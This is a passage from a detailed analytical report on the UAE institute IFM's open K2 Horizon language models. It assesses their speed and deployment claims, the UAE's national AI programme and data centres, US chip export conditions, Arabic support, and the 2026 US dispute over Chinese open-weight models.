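MBZUAI said at launch that a technique called diffusion distillation made the models "roughly 3X" faster without making their answers worse. The K2 Team's report calls the technique Uno and gives a speed-up of "up to 2.2×". IFM has released Uno only for the 7B and 0.9B models.

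When a model serves a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the parameters from memory again for each token, and its capacity for arithmetic is partly idle. Uno uses the spare capacity to guess several tokens ahead:

1. IFM's engineers add small tables of parameters, called adapters, to the finished model. If $W$ is one of the model's original tables, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}UD$$

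Here $U$ and $D$ are two narrow tables, $r$ is their width (128) and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor (256).

2. The engineers keep the original parameters fixed and train only the adapters, so that they predict a whole block of tokens at once and match what the original model would have written one token at a time. For the 7B, this took about 60 hours on 64 H200s, or roughly 0.5% of the computing needed to rebuild the model.

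3. To write text, the model starts with a row of random tokens after the existing text. In one pass, the adapters turn the random tokens into guesses. This resembles the way diffusion models turn random noise into an image.

4. In a second pass, the original model checks all the guesses together. If the adapters gave a token probability $q$ and the original model gives it probability $p$, the program accepts the guess with probability $\min(1, p/q)$.

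5. At the first rejection, the program discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the tokens that the adapters had rated too low. If it accepts every guess, it adds one more token.

This procedure preserves the original model's behaviour exactly. If the adapters propose a word 50% of the time but the original model would choose it only 30% of the time, the program accepts 60% of those proposals, so the word appears 30% of the time. MBZUAI's claim that Uno does not degrade the answers is therefore well founded.

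The speed claim is not. With a block of $B$ tokens, two passes produce between 2 and $B+1$ tokens, so the average per pass cannot exceed $(B+1)/2$. The K2 Team used blocks of 16 for a single request and blocks of four for a busy server, where the chip has less idle capacity. The 7B averaged 2.7 tokens per pass with the larger blocks and 1.9 with the smaller ones. Each pass also takes longer than in ordinary writing, so the actual gain in speed is lower:

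| Model | Speed-up with one request | Speed-up with 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.2× | 1.5× |
| 0.9B | 1.2× | 1.2× |

The team measured these speeds on one H200, with 1,024 tokens of input and 8,192 of output. It fixed the number of accepted guesses at the average from other tests, so the speed-up on real questions will vary. None of its results for K2 Horizon reaches a threefold speed-up. MBZUAI didn't explain its threefold figure, which may be 2.7 tokens per pass rounded up. The claim is also misleading for the whole family, since four of the six models, including the flagship, have no Uno adapters.

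### Model routing and the watch

MBZUAI also advertised "dynamic model routing", which would send each task to the most cost-effective K2 Horizon model. This could save money by using the 7B for easy requests and the flagship for hard ones. But the K2 Team's report has no section on it, and the list of published code includes no program for it. The routers the team describes choose between experts inside a single model. IFM may have a working system, but there are no published results to judge it by.

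The claim that the smallest model can run on a watch has also not been demonstrated. Hector Liu described the 0.9B as "small enough to run on a watch", and Combs (2026) repeated the claim in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. The K2 Team reports no test on a watch. It measured the 0.9B's speed on an H200, a data-centre chip, and its example for personal computers is the 36B-A4B on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

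The 0.9B model might run on a watch for short texts. At about four bits per parameter, its weights would take roughly 0.6 gigabytes, and smartwatches typically have one or two gigabytes of memory. But this compression lowered its average score from 58.8% to 53.5%. The tests also allowed up to 65,536 tokens of context, and storing the information for that many tokens takes 3.5 gibibytes. A watch would have to limit the model to much shorter reasoning, and the model's accuracy under that limit is unknown.

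## The national AI programme and its computing power

K2 Horizon is a small part of a national programme that began more than seven years before IFM existed. The UAE wants AI agents to do much of its government's work and wants to sell computing power to other countries. It relies mainly on American companies and the Abu Dhabi group G42 for both, and many of the projects it advertises are unfinished.

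### What the UAE wants from AI

The UAE government launched its first AI strategy in October 2017, according to its *UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The government's longer *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* sets the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2031. Its eight objectives start with building "a reputation as an AI destination" and include using AI in government, training workers and attracting leading researchers. The priority sectors are energy, logistics, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity.

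Officials planned to adopt AI first and later move on to "building and exporting it", the stage to which K2 Horizon belongs. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, wrote in the strategy's foreword, "The UAE will build an AI economy, not wait for one," and Xing used almost the same words when he launched K2 Horizon. MBZUAI recommended the smallest model for energy, logistics, healthcare and public services, the first three of which are priority sectors in the strategy.

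Al Olama wrote that AI could generate up to AED 335 billion ($91 billion) in extra growth. Officials calculated this upper limit by assuming that every industry would automate as much as the technology of the time allowed, which would raise output by 26%.

The newer targets concern the government itself. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced that agentic AI would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years, as Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reported. On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy with more detailed goals:

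- train 80,000 federal employees in AI
- cut the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies by at least half
- improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%
- run at least 90% of agentic models and systems on secure government infrastructure

The deadline for the main target is unclear. Two years from the first announcement is April 2028, but in August officials still said the target was two years away, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026). They said the same in late November.

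Officials also describe the target in different ways. In October Al Olama said AI agents would provide half of all federal services, the newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported. In November Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, the deputy prime minister, spoke of moving half of all sectors, services and processes to "operating models" based on agentic AI, according to Al Bayan. A department could meet the second description by giving its staff an agent, without letting the agent deal with the public. The goal for quality and accuracy is even harder to check, because a service that is already 95% accurate cannot become 90% more accurate unless officials mean that it will make 90% fewer errors.

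Separately, the government of Abu Dhabi, the emirate that funds MBZUAI, announced in January 2025 that it would spend AED 13 billion ($3.5 billion) by 2027 to become the world's first "AI-native" government. The plan includes more than 200 AI applications and puts all the government's systems on a sovereign cloud.

### Who does what

| Body | Part in the programme | Money and dates |
|---|---|---|
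| Federal government | Sets national targets and runs a shared AI platform for its departments | Two-year target announced in April 2026 |
| Government of Abu Dhabi | Funds MBZUAI and TII and is moving its own services to AI | AED 13 billion for 2025–2027 |
| MBZUAI | Trains students and officials, and makes the K2 models through IFM | Established in 2019, IFM added in May 2025 |
| TII | Makes the Falcon models | First large Falcon models in 2023 |
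| G42 | Builds data centres, runs cloud services and sells AI to the government | Leads the $30 billion Stargate UAE project, under construction since 2025 |
| MGX | Invests in AI companies and data centres | Founded in March 2024 |

Mubadala and G42 set up MGX, which invests mostly abroad. It was one of the first investors in Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In October 2025 it joined a group that agreed to buy the American company Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. MGX also owns stakes in American AI laboratories, so Abu Dhabi has invested in K2 Horizon's competitors.

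The division of labour is less clear at the top, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs G42, MGX and the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. He can in principle coordinate all of them. But neither the federal strategy nor the large investments depend on IFM producing a leading model.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, Presidents Mohamed bin Zayed and Donald Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that G42 would build and operate with American companies. The campus would use nuclear, solar and gas power and serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population.

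The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for which G42 has partnered with OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, Cisco and SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced AI models, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

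Very little of this exists yet:

| Part | Planned capacity | State on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First two buildings of Stargate UAE | 200 megawatts | Construction finished, commissioning beginning |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 800 megawatts | Not finished |
| Rest of the campus | 4,000 megawatts | Planned, with the locations under review |

In June, officials expected the first phase to operate before the end of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has now finished the two buildings and is preparing the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Khazna has built the first 200 megawatts but has not yet put them into service, because the power, cooling and other equipment must first be tested, a step called commissioning.

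News reports can make the project sound further along than it is. A caption in *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) describes the first phase as complete, but Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1-gigawatt cluster. The two buildings make up a fifth of that cluster and 4% of the planned campus. Khazna is also due to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another of the seven emirates.

At full size, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If that assumes all 5 gigawatts run continuously, the country's demand now averages about 20 gigawatts. Few countries could add so much supply for one industry, and the UAE's ability to do so is a large part of what it offers American companies.

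War has made the plan harder to carry out. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the campus plan. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country, and officials were considering air defences and underground sites. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but that it kept the details under review.

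These risks hardly affect K2 Horizon itself, because IFM has published the weights and copies exist on machines around the world. But an attack on a data centre in Abu Dhabi could destroy the computers that IFM would need to train a successor.

### Washington's conditions

American officials attached conditions because they feared that China would obtain the chips or rent time on them. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent the chips from being diverted. The two governments agreed to strengthen the checks on who uses the computers, and the U.S. Department of Commerce said that the capacity was reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large clouds.

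Because IFM is neither a hyperscaler nor a cloud provider, it would have to rent capacity to train a model on the campus. The supplier would have to be a company that both governments accept, such as an American cloud provider or, if approved, G42's Core42. The UAE could not simply assign the machines to its own laboratory, even though they would be in the country.

The Straits Times reported that the UAE also agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for chips and other technology. G42 had already begun to leave China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Two months later Microsoft invested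 $1.5 billion in G42 under an assurance agreement that the US and UAE governments supported.

K2 Horizon is in tension with a promise to cut AI ties with China. More than a year after the agreement, IFM used Chinese models from Moonshot and DeepSeek to write most of the flagship's fine-tuning demonstrations. IFM could download those models without buying anything or giving a Chinese company access to its computers, so using them does not create the risk of diversion that worried Washington. But a stricter American administration could object to a national model trained on the output of Chinese ones, especially if IFM wanted scarce chips to build the next version.

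### Chips licensed and chips delivered

In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The export licences that the American government and Microsoft announced later that year covered far fewer chips. Chips licensed for export have not necessarily been delivered.

Microsoft received the first large export licences. In November 2025 it said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 NVIDIA A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. In September the Trump administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s as newer GB300 chips. Each GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, so the September licences covered far fewer than 60,400 physical chips.

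On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Deliveries resumed after a licence was issued, but the authorisation sets only an upper limit and doesn't show how many chips G42 has installed.

A rack of 72 GB300s draws about 135 kilowatts, or a little under 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, all 35,000 chips would need about 66 megawatts, roughly a third of the 200-megawatt capacity of the two finished buildings. Filling both buildings would take about 107,000 such chips, or fewer if cooling uses part of that capacity. The additional chips would have to come through further approvals or licences held by American companies, which is consistent with a campus built mainly for those companies.

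The United States tightened its rules again a year later. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using NVIDIA chips abroad without importing them.

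The rule closes off a group of potential large customers for the Gulf. A data-centre owner in Abu Dhabi that rented much of its capacity to a Chinese laboratory could no longer rely on the chips' location alone for protection. The effect on the new campus should be small, because its operators already had to restrict access to approved companies. The rule also does not appear to affect how IFM made K2 Horizon, because running a downloaded Chinese model on one's own chips supplies no computing power to China.

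### K2 Horizon's share of the effort

IFM has not published what K2 Horizon cost. By the earlier estimate, repeating the pre-training and mid-training of all six models would take about 6.5 million H200-hours. At the illustrative price of $3 an hour, that is about $19 million, less than a tenth of 1% of Stargate UAE's $30 billion. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed runs, synthetic data and post-training, but even if the true cost was ten times higher, it would be below 1%.

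Comparing power demand gives a similar result. The longest-context stages of the flagship's training could use at most 2,048 H200 chips at once. In servers that draw about 10 kilowatts for every eight chips, those chips would need some 2.6 megawatts, just over 1% of the capacity of the campus's first two buildings.

K2 Horizon cost a small fraction of what the data centres cost, and it gives the UAE researchers who know how to build a large model and a product that carries the country's name abroad. The release is weak evidence of the UAE's computing power, since a country with no gigawatt campus could have afforded the same training. Middle East AI News described IFM as a "primary engine" of the UAE's economic diversification and sovereign technology strategy, which is hard to reconcile with how little the model cost compared with the data centres.

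### The training of 80,000 employees

At the launch of K2 Horizon, MBZUAI presented itself as an integral part of the country's AI transformation, "training 80,000 federal employees as agentic AI experts". It trains them in partnership with the federal authority for government human resources.

In late November, training 80,000 people was still a government target. According to Ata, in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*, the government had just brought in nine companies to help: Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. MBZUAI therefore shares the work with these companies. Officials have not said how many employees have finished a course or how long the courses last.

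The word "experts" also seems too strong. Ata describes courses and workshops at several levels that help employees use agentic AI in their daily work. Presumably most will learn to use and supervise these systems, as civil servants need to, and few will learn to build them.

The training could still benefit K2 Horizon, because officials often buy the tools they learned on and MBZUAI could teach with its own models. But four of the nine companies are American cloud providers or software makers with their own products to promote, and there is no sign that K2 Horizon is part of the curriculum.

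### Whether the government uses the models

The federal government's shared platform is called FedAI, and ministries will use it to build and run AI agents. On 27 November officials named its first 17 partners:

| Group | Partners |
|---|---|
| G42 and its companies | G42, Inception42, Presight, Core42 |
| Foreign technology companies | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Oracle, IBM, Cohere |
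| Other partners | Etisalat, du, Moro Hub, SAAL, Open Innovation, Arabic.AI, EDC |

Neither MBZUAI nor TII is on the list. TII has at least an indirect role in the training programme through ai71, a company that its parent council set up to sell AI products. IFM has no such company among the partners. When MBZUAI launched the K2 Horizon models, it did not name any ministry that used them, and no government deployment was publicly known by early December.

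K2 Horizon could still reach ministries through other partners. FedAI offers what Al Bayan described as sovereign hosting for open models, on infrastructure the government controls. At the launch, MBZUAI listed Amazon Web Services and Compass, Core42's service for running models, among the services offering access to K2 Horizon. Both companies are FedAI partners, so a ministry would not need a new supplier to try the model.

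The Cabinet's target of running 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure also favours models of this kind, because a ministry can download them instead of relying on a foreign company's data centre. Closed models could meet the target too, because some companies install them on their customers' machines, and American cloud companies can build separate facilities for a government.

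The programme doesn't depend on full openness either. A ministry can host a model if it has the weights and a suitable licence, and Qwen and many other open-weight models provide both. Training data would help a ministry investigate why a model gave a biased answer, or retrain the model without damaging its older skills. But IFM could share that data privately with the government, including the parts it has withheld from everyone else. The case for publishing the data therefore rests on benefits outside the UAE's ministries.

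Officials have meanwhile chosen foreign models for prominent projects. Gulf News reported that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI had launched an initiative to make the emirate's rules readable by AI and speed up public services. The federal government has also announced Mira, an assistant for its services, available from March 2027. Building Mira on K2 Horizon would be much stronger evidence of national adoption than the launch announcement was.

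### What K2 Horizon offers Arabic speakers

Arabic is the UAE's official language, so a model for its public services has to handle it well. IFM prepared K2 Horizon for Arabic by training its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, on text that was about a quarter Arabic.

Arabic writers attach small words to larger ones, so "and with their books" is a single written word. A tokenizer built mostly from English text may break such a word into many tokens, almost letter by letter. If it needs twice as many tokens for the same passage, an Arabic speaker pays twice as much for a service priced by the token, waits longer, and can fit only half as much text into the model's context. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Arabic avoids much of this because its vocabulary includes whole Arabic words and common word parts.

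How good a model is at Arabic depends mainly on how much Arabic it learns from, rather than on how efficient its tokenizer is. Arabic made up only an estimated 2% of the training data. For the flagship, that comes to nearly 300 billion tokens, more than twice the 116 billion used for the first Jais in 2023 but only about half of the 600 billion used for Jais 2.

IFM has not vouched for the models' Arabic. The day after the launch, Cornelißen checked the languages declared on the model pages and found only English, plus Chinese for the 0.9B model. Cornelißen, writing for German readers, pointed out that an unlisted language may still work but that nobody vouches for it, which is also true of Arabic. The 15 tests on which IFM compared the flagship with its rivals don't measure Arabic either.

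The omission may reflect caution, since developers often declare only the languages they have tested thoroughly, and IFM concentrated its post-training on agentic tasks with mostly English tools. It may also reflect a division of labour, since IFM helps make Jais and TII has Falcon-Emirati for the local dialect. The government has recruited Arabic.AI, a UAE company founded in 2008, to contribute its Arabic-language technology to FedAI, according to Wamda's *Arabic.AI joins UAE government's FedAI ecosystem as founding partner* (2026).

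A developer could improve K2 Horizon's Arabic, because the licence allows further training and the tokenizer already suits the language. The main obstacle is that the Arabic data was withheld, so the developer would have to assemble a replacement.

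## Between closed US laboratories and Chinese open-weight developers

The UAE's ministries can use K2 Horizon without its training data being public. Any benefit to the country from publishing the data must therefore come mainly through people abroad, such as researchers, customers and regulators. These people can already choose between closed American models and Chinese open-weight ones.

### What each side publishes

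OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much more about how their best models behave than about how they made them. Both publish long reports on safety tests and documents describing how they want their models to act, but they do not reveal how many parameters their best models have.

The main Chinese developers release weights on differing terms:

- DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has even fewer conditions than Apache 2.0.
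- Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for its open Qwen3 models but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.
- Moonshot added a condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in 2025. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.
- Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, used the MIT licence for GLM-4.5 in 2025 but wrote its own for GLM-5.3.

Each company can tighten its terms or hold back the weights of its next model. As of October, Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

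Reuters wrote in The Express Tribune that the open-weight releases of some Chinese developers give "limited insight into how they were built". This is fair about their data, but it understates how much DeepSeek, at least, has disclosed about its methods. DeepSeek's papers describe its mixture-of-experts design well enough for IFM to use it in two K2 Horizon models.

| Models | Weights | Pre-training data | Checkpoints from during training |
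|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) | Private | Private | Private |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Public | Private | Private |
| Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM | Public for most models | Private | Private |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Public | Mostly public | Few |
| K2 Horizon (IFM) | Public | Mostly public | 380 |

OpenAI and NVIDIA are exceptions to the contrast between closed American laboratories and open Chinese ones. OpenAI released GPT-OSS under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and NVIDIA publishes much of its training data. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the smaller Olmo models, publishes even more than IFM. IFM's position therefore differs from those of OpenAI and Moonshot, but other American developers share much of it. IFM is unusual mainly because it is a state-founded institution outside the United States and China that publishes this much about a model this large.

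### The dispute over open weights in summer 2026

In its launch announcement, MBZUAI wrote that K2 Horizon's openness went "well beyond the 'open weights' dialogue" of recent headlines, alluding to an American dispute about Chinese models.

The dispute broke out in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the best American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, or training its own model on Fable's output. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Officials also considered a trade blacklist and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

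On 24 July NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single provider. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but opposed a ban. They also defended distillation as a common technique, but treated unlawfully extracting value from closed models as a separate problem.

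Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed the letter at first, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban, according to Fortune (2026). ComplexDiscovery soon counted 77 signatories. A later version lists more than 250, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic. MBZUAI, IFM and G42 are not on it either.

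The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. Anthropic declined to comment on the report, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already denied, in a statement published by the company, that it had ever advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Both accounts may be true, because the first two measures would slow Chinese developers without banning their models.

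The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October it had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation, though Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons. It was relying instead on technical defences, procurement bans and domestic competition, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

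MBZUAI was right that K2 Horizon goes further than the open weights these companies were defending. But the Americans were mostly arguing about who may use Chinese models rather than how much developers should disclose. The signatories mentioned training data only briefly, when they asked for investment in shared data sets and tools. For the UAE, the dispute was more useful in showing companies that building on Chinese models carries a political risk.

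### Researchers and talent

Full openness could help IFM recruit, because researchers build their careers on published work. Outsiders who study the models also learn IFM's tools and may later join the institute or work with it. IFM's offices abroad let it hire from a wider pool, but some of the expertise the UAE pays for stays outside the country.

Research papers that use the checkpoints would be good evidence of IFM's reach. So far the American Olmo models are ahead, as four studies from 2026 illustrate:

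- *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 37 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, from the start of a 1-billion-parameter model's training. All the study's main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware.
- *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared 30 of the 267 published checkpoints of a model of the same size.
- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used reinforcement learning with random rewards to probe the mathematical ability of a 7-billion-parameter model at 37 points in its training.
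- *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) resumed the training of a small Olmo model on public data, to measure how far copies with tiny differences drift apart.

The four papers show that some researchers need more than finished weights and want small models with many checkpoints. Four papers are a small sample, however, and the first two came out before K2 Horizon. The two earlier base models in the K2 series had 65 and 70 billion parameters, too many for most work of this kind.

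K2 Horizon's 0.9B model suits these researchers much better, although IFM published only 36 checkpoints of it. At IFM's usual interval of 5,000 steps, the first study would have had about seven checkpoints instead of 37. IFM is more likely to attract researchers who want to compare models of different sizes trained on the same text.

### Downloads and standing abroad

A popular model can bring its country prestige, as Qwen has done for China. K2 Horizon had few downloads at first. The day after the launch, Cornelißen found between 151 and 220 downloads for each of the six models, or at most 1,320 in total.

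Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face and added up their downloads by the developer's region:

| Region | Downloads by March 2025 (millions) | Downloads by March 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 1,150 |
| United States | 177 | 723 |
| Europe | 65 | 163 |

Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of these downloads. In February 2026 it had 153.6 million, or about 5.5 million a day, more than 4,000 times K2 Horizon's early total. This comparison exaggerates the difference because Qwen has many more models, automated programs download the same files repeatedly, and K2 Horizon had been out for only a day.

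K2 Horizon's predecessor, *K2-V2*, had longer to find users but attracted little attention. By August 2026, eight months after its release, it had 34 likes on Hugging Face, where IFM had 614 followers. Lambert and Brand sort developers into only three regions and name none from the UAE.

Derived models, which other developers make by training an existing model further, are stronger evidence of use than downloads. In February 2026, 69% of new derived models were based on Qwen. IFM's openness should be an advantage, since having the original training data makes further training easier. But the most prominent model built on K2-V2 is IFM's own K2 Think V2.

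Some of Lambert and Brand's results are encouraging for IFM. About three-quarters of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the sizes at which K2 Horizon compares best with its rivals. Newcomers can also succeed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times Lambert and Brand's download target for models of their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of their targets. However, unlike IFM, OpenAI and NVIDIA were already famous among developers.

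*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models in their research. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Dunivin attributed the recent growth to good Chinese models that happened to be open-weight, rather than to a general turn toward open science among scientists.

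The same study suggests that IFM might find users among scientists with no observed link to China. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 9.2% of these scientists' papers used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 37.1% of papers with Chinese institutional affiliations. Twice as many of their papers, 18.5%, used open-weight models from elsewhere. They are evidently willing to use non-Chinese open models, but IFM has to compete with Meta, Google, Mistral and many smaller developers to attract them.

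The UAE also does not always get credit for its models. The European Open Source AI Index links to the data, weights and code of K2 Think V2, which is independent recognition of IFM's openness. But it lists LLM360 as the organisation behind the model, and describes LLM360 as an initiative to fully open-source language models.

### Customers for computing power

NVIDIA can profit from free models because the people who run them need chips. Huang said in January 2026 that open models generated one in every four tokens (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The UAE could profit similarly if foreign customers ran K2 Horizon in its data centres.

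There is little sign of this so far. MBZUAI named four services offering K2 Horizon at launch, and only Compass, run by G42's Core42, belongs to a UAE company. The others were Cerebras, Amazon Web Services and Nebius. Baseten, another hosting company, lists the 0.9B model. None of them has to pay IFM. In October, Artificial Analysis found only one provider of the flagship, and it charged nothing.

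Even a customer who wants to rent computing power in Abu Dhabi doesn't need K2 Horizon, since Qwen and GPT-OSS would run on the same machines. The new campus is also meant mainly for American cloud companies, which have many other models to run. Selling computing power is therefore a weak reason for the UAE to publish a model, and an even weaker reason to publish its training data.

### Buyers wary of Washington and Beijing

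Some buyers don't want to depend on either the US or China. An American company could cut off its service, and the US government could penalise companies that use Chinese models. K2 Horizon comes from the UAE, under a licence that IFM cannot revoke. A buyer can also search most of the pre-training data for propaganda or deliberately planted text, which is impossible with Qwen or Kimi.

Safety is another reason for distrust of Chinese models. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a test that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. The result applies only to the versions tested, and a buyer could not assume that K2 Horizon is safer just because its data are public.

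IFM's use of Kimi K3 as a teacher also makes K2 Horizon less neutral than it looks. If Kratsios was right about Moonshot, K2 Horizon learned some of its agentic skills indirectly from Anthropic's Fable. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training on American models' output. The review makes his accusation at least plausible but does not prove it.

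A cautious buyer would have most reason to inspect what K2 Horizon learned from Kimi, but fine-tuning is the least transparent stage of the release because IFM has not published the finished data. The buyer also has other options outside the United States and China, such as France's Mistral.

No foreign government was publicly known to use K2 Horizon by early December, and MBZUAI named none at the launch. This limits what officials can claim now, but it is weak evidence about the model's prospects because three months is a short time for government procurement.

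### Influence on regulators

Xing told Reuters that IFM wanted to set a standard for judging whether a release is "truly open". He also wanted to show policymakers and regulators that open models can perform competitively. If policymakers and regulators agreed, they might ask closed developers to disclose more or ease the rules for open ones. The UAE would then have helped to shape the rules for a technology that it mostly buys from abroad.

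K2 Horizon was released too late to affect the American decision in the summer. The administration had already stepped back under pressure from companies with far more influence in Washington than a university in Abu Dhabi. The release also does not address Amodei's main point about regulation, since a developer can publish all its data and still release a dangerous model.

IFM is more likely to influence how officials define openness. A regulator who hears that publishing training data and checkpoints is impractical can point to the 21.6 terabytes and 380 checkpoints that the K2 Team lists. But a company can argue that requiring full disclosure is too demanding, because even IFM, a publicly funded institute that believes in full openness, withholds its Arabic text and fine-tuning data.

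### The sceptical case and IFM's answer

A sceptic would say that few people want what IFM is giving away. Chinese developers offer stronger models with far more users, and most people who run a model need only its weights. A company choosing a coding assistant cares about quality and price and will probably never open the training data. Dunivin's findings suggest that most scientists choose models similarly.

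Xing's answer, reported by tbreak, is that science depends on researchers being able to check one another's data and methods and build on the results. In MBZUAI's *K2* (2025), IFM described its earlier base model as an attempt to push back against opaque AI development. Xing's answer is a good one for people who study or build models, but it gives ordinary users little reason to accept a weaker model in return for files they don't need.

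But the UAE does not need millions of users to justify a project that cost far less than its data centres. A few hundred researchers who learn IFM's methods might be worth more to the country than many anonymous downloads. The sceptic's argument is much stronger against the claim that K2 Horizon makes the UAE a leader in AI than against the decision to publish.

The Chinese lead could also shrink. Tighter American chip rules and new defences against distillation have delayed releases such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of the usual six, if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

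IFM would gain less from this than it might seem, because slower progress in China would also leave IFM with older teacher models. American developers also compete for the same users. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Washington has chosen to support American open models instead, which leaves the UAE a smaller opening than a ban would have.

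### Abu Dhabi's stakes in the closed laboratories

Abu Dhabi has also invested, through MGX, in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, whose secrecy IFM criticises. A sceptic would say these investments show that the emirate expects the most valuable AI to come from those companies.

MGX's shares can also be understood as one half of a hedge, with K2 Horizon as the other. The shares should rise in value if customers keep paying for closed models, but they don't protect the emirate's access to AI, because a minority shareholder has no right to a company's weights and could not stop Washington from restricting the company's services. K2 Horizon protects that access and gives the UAE people who know how to build open models, which will matter if such models become good enough for most work. It earns nothing directly, since anyone can use it for free.

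The two halves would conflict if IFM became very successful. A free model as good as OpenAI's would put pressure on OpenAI's prices, and therefore on the value of MGX's shares. At K2 Horizon's present level this is hardly a concern, and Abu Dhabi can support both. Abu Dhabi's commitment to openness would be tested only if IFM built a model good enough to take customers from the companies MGX has invested in.

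The hedge explains why the UAE would build its own model but not why it would publish it, since an unpublished model would protect the UAE's access just as well.

### Switzerland and South Korea

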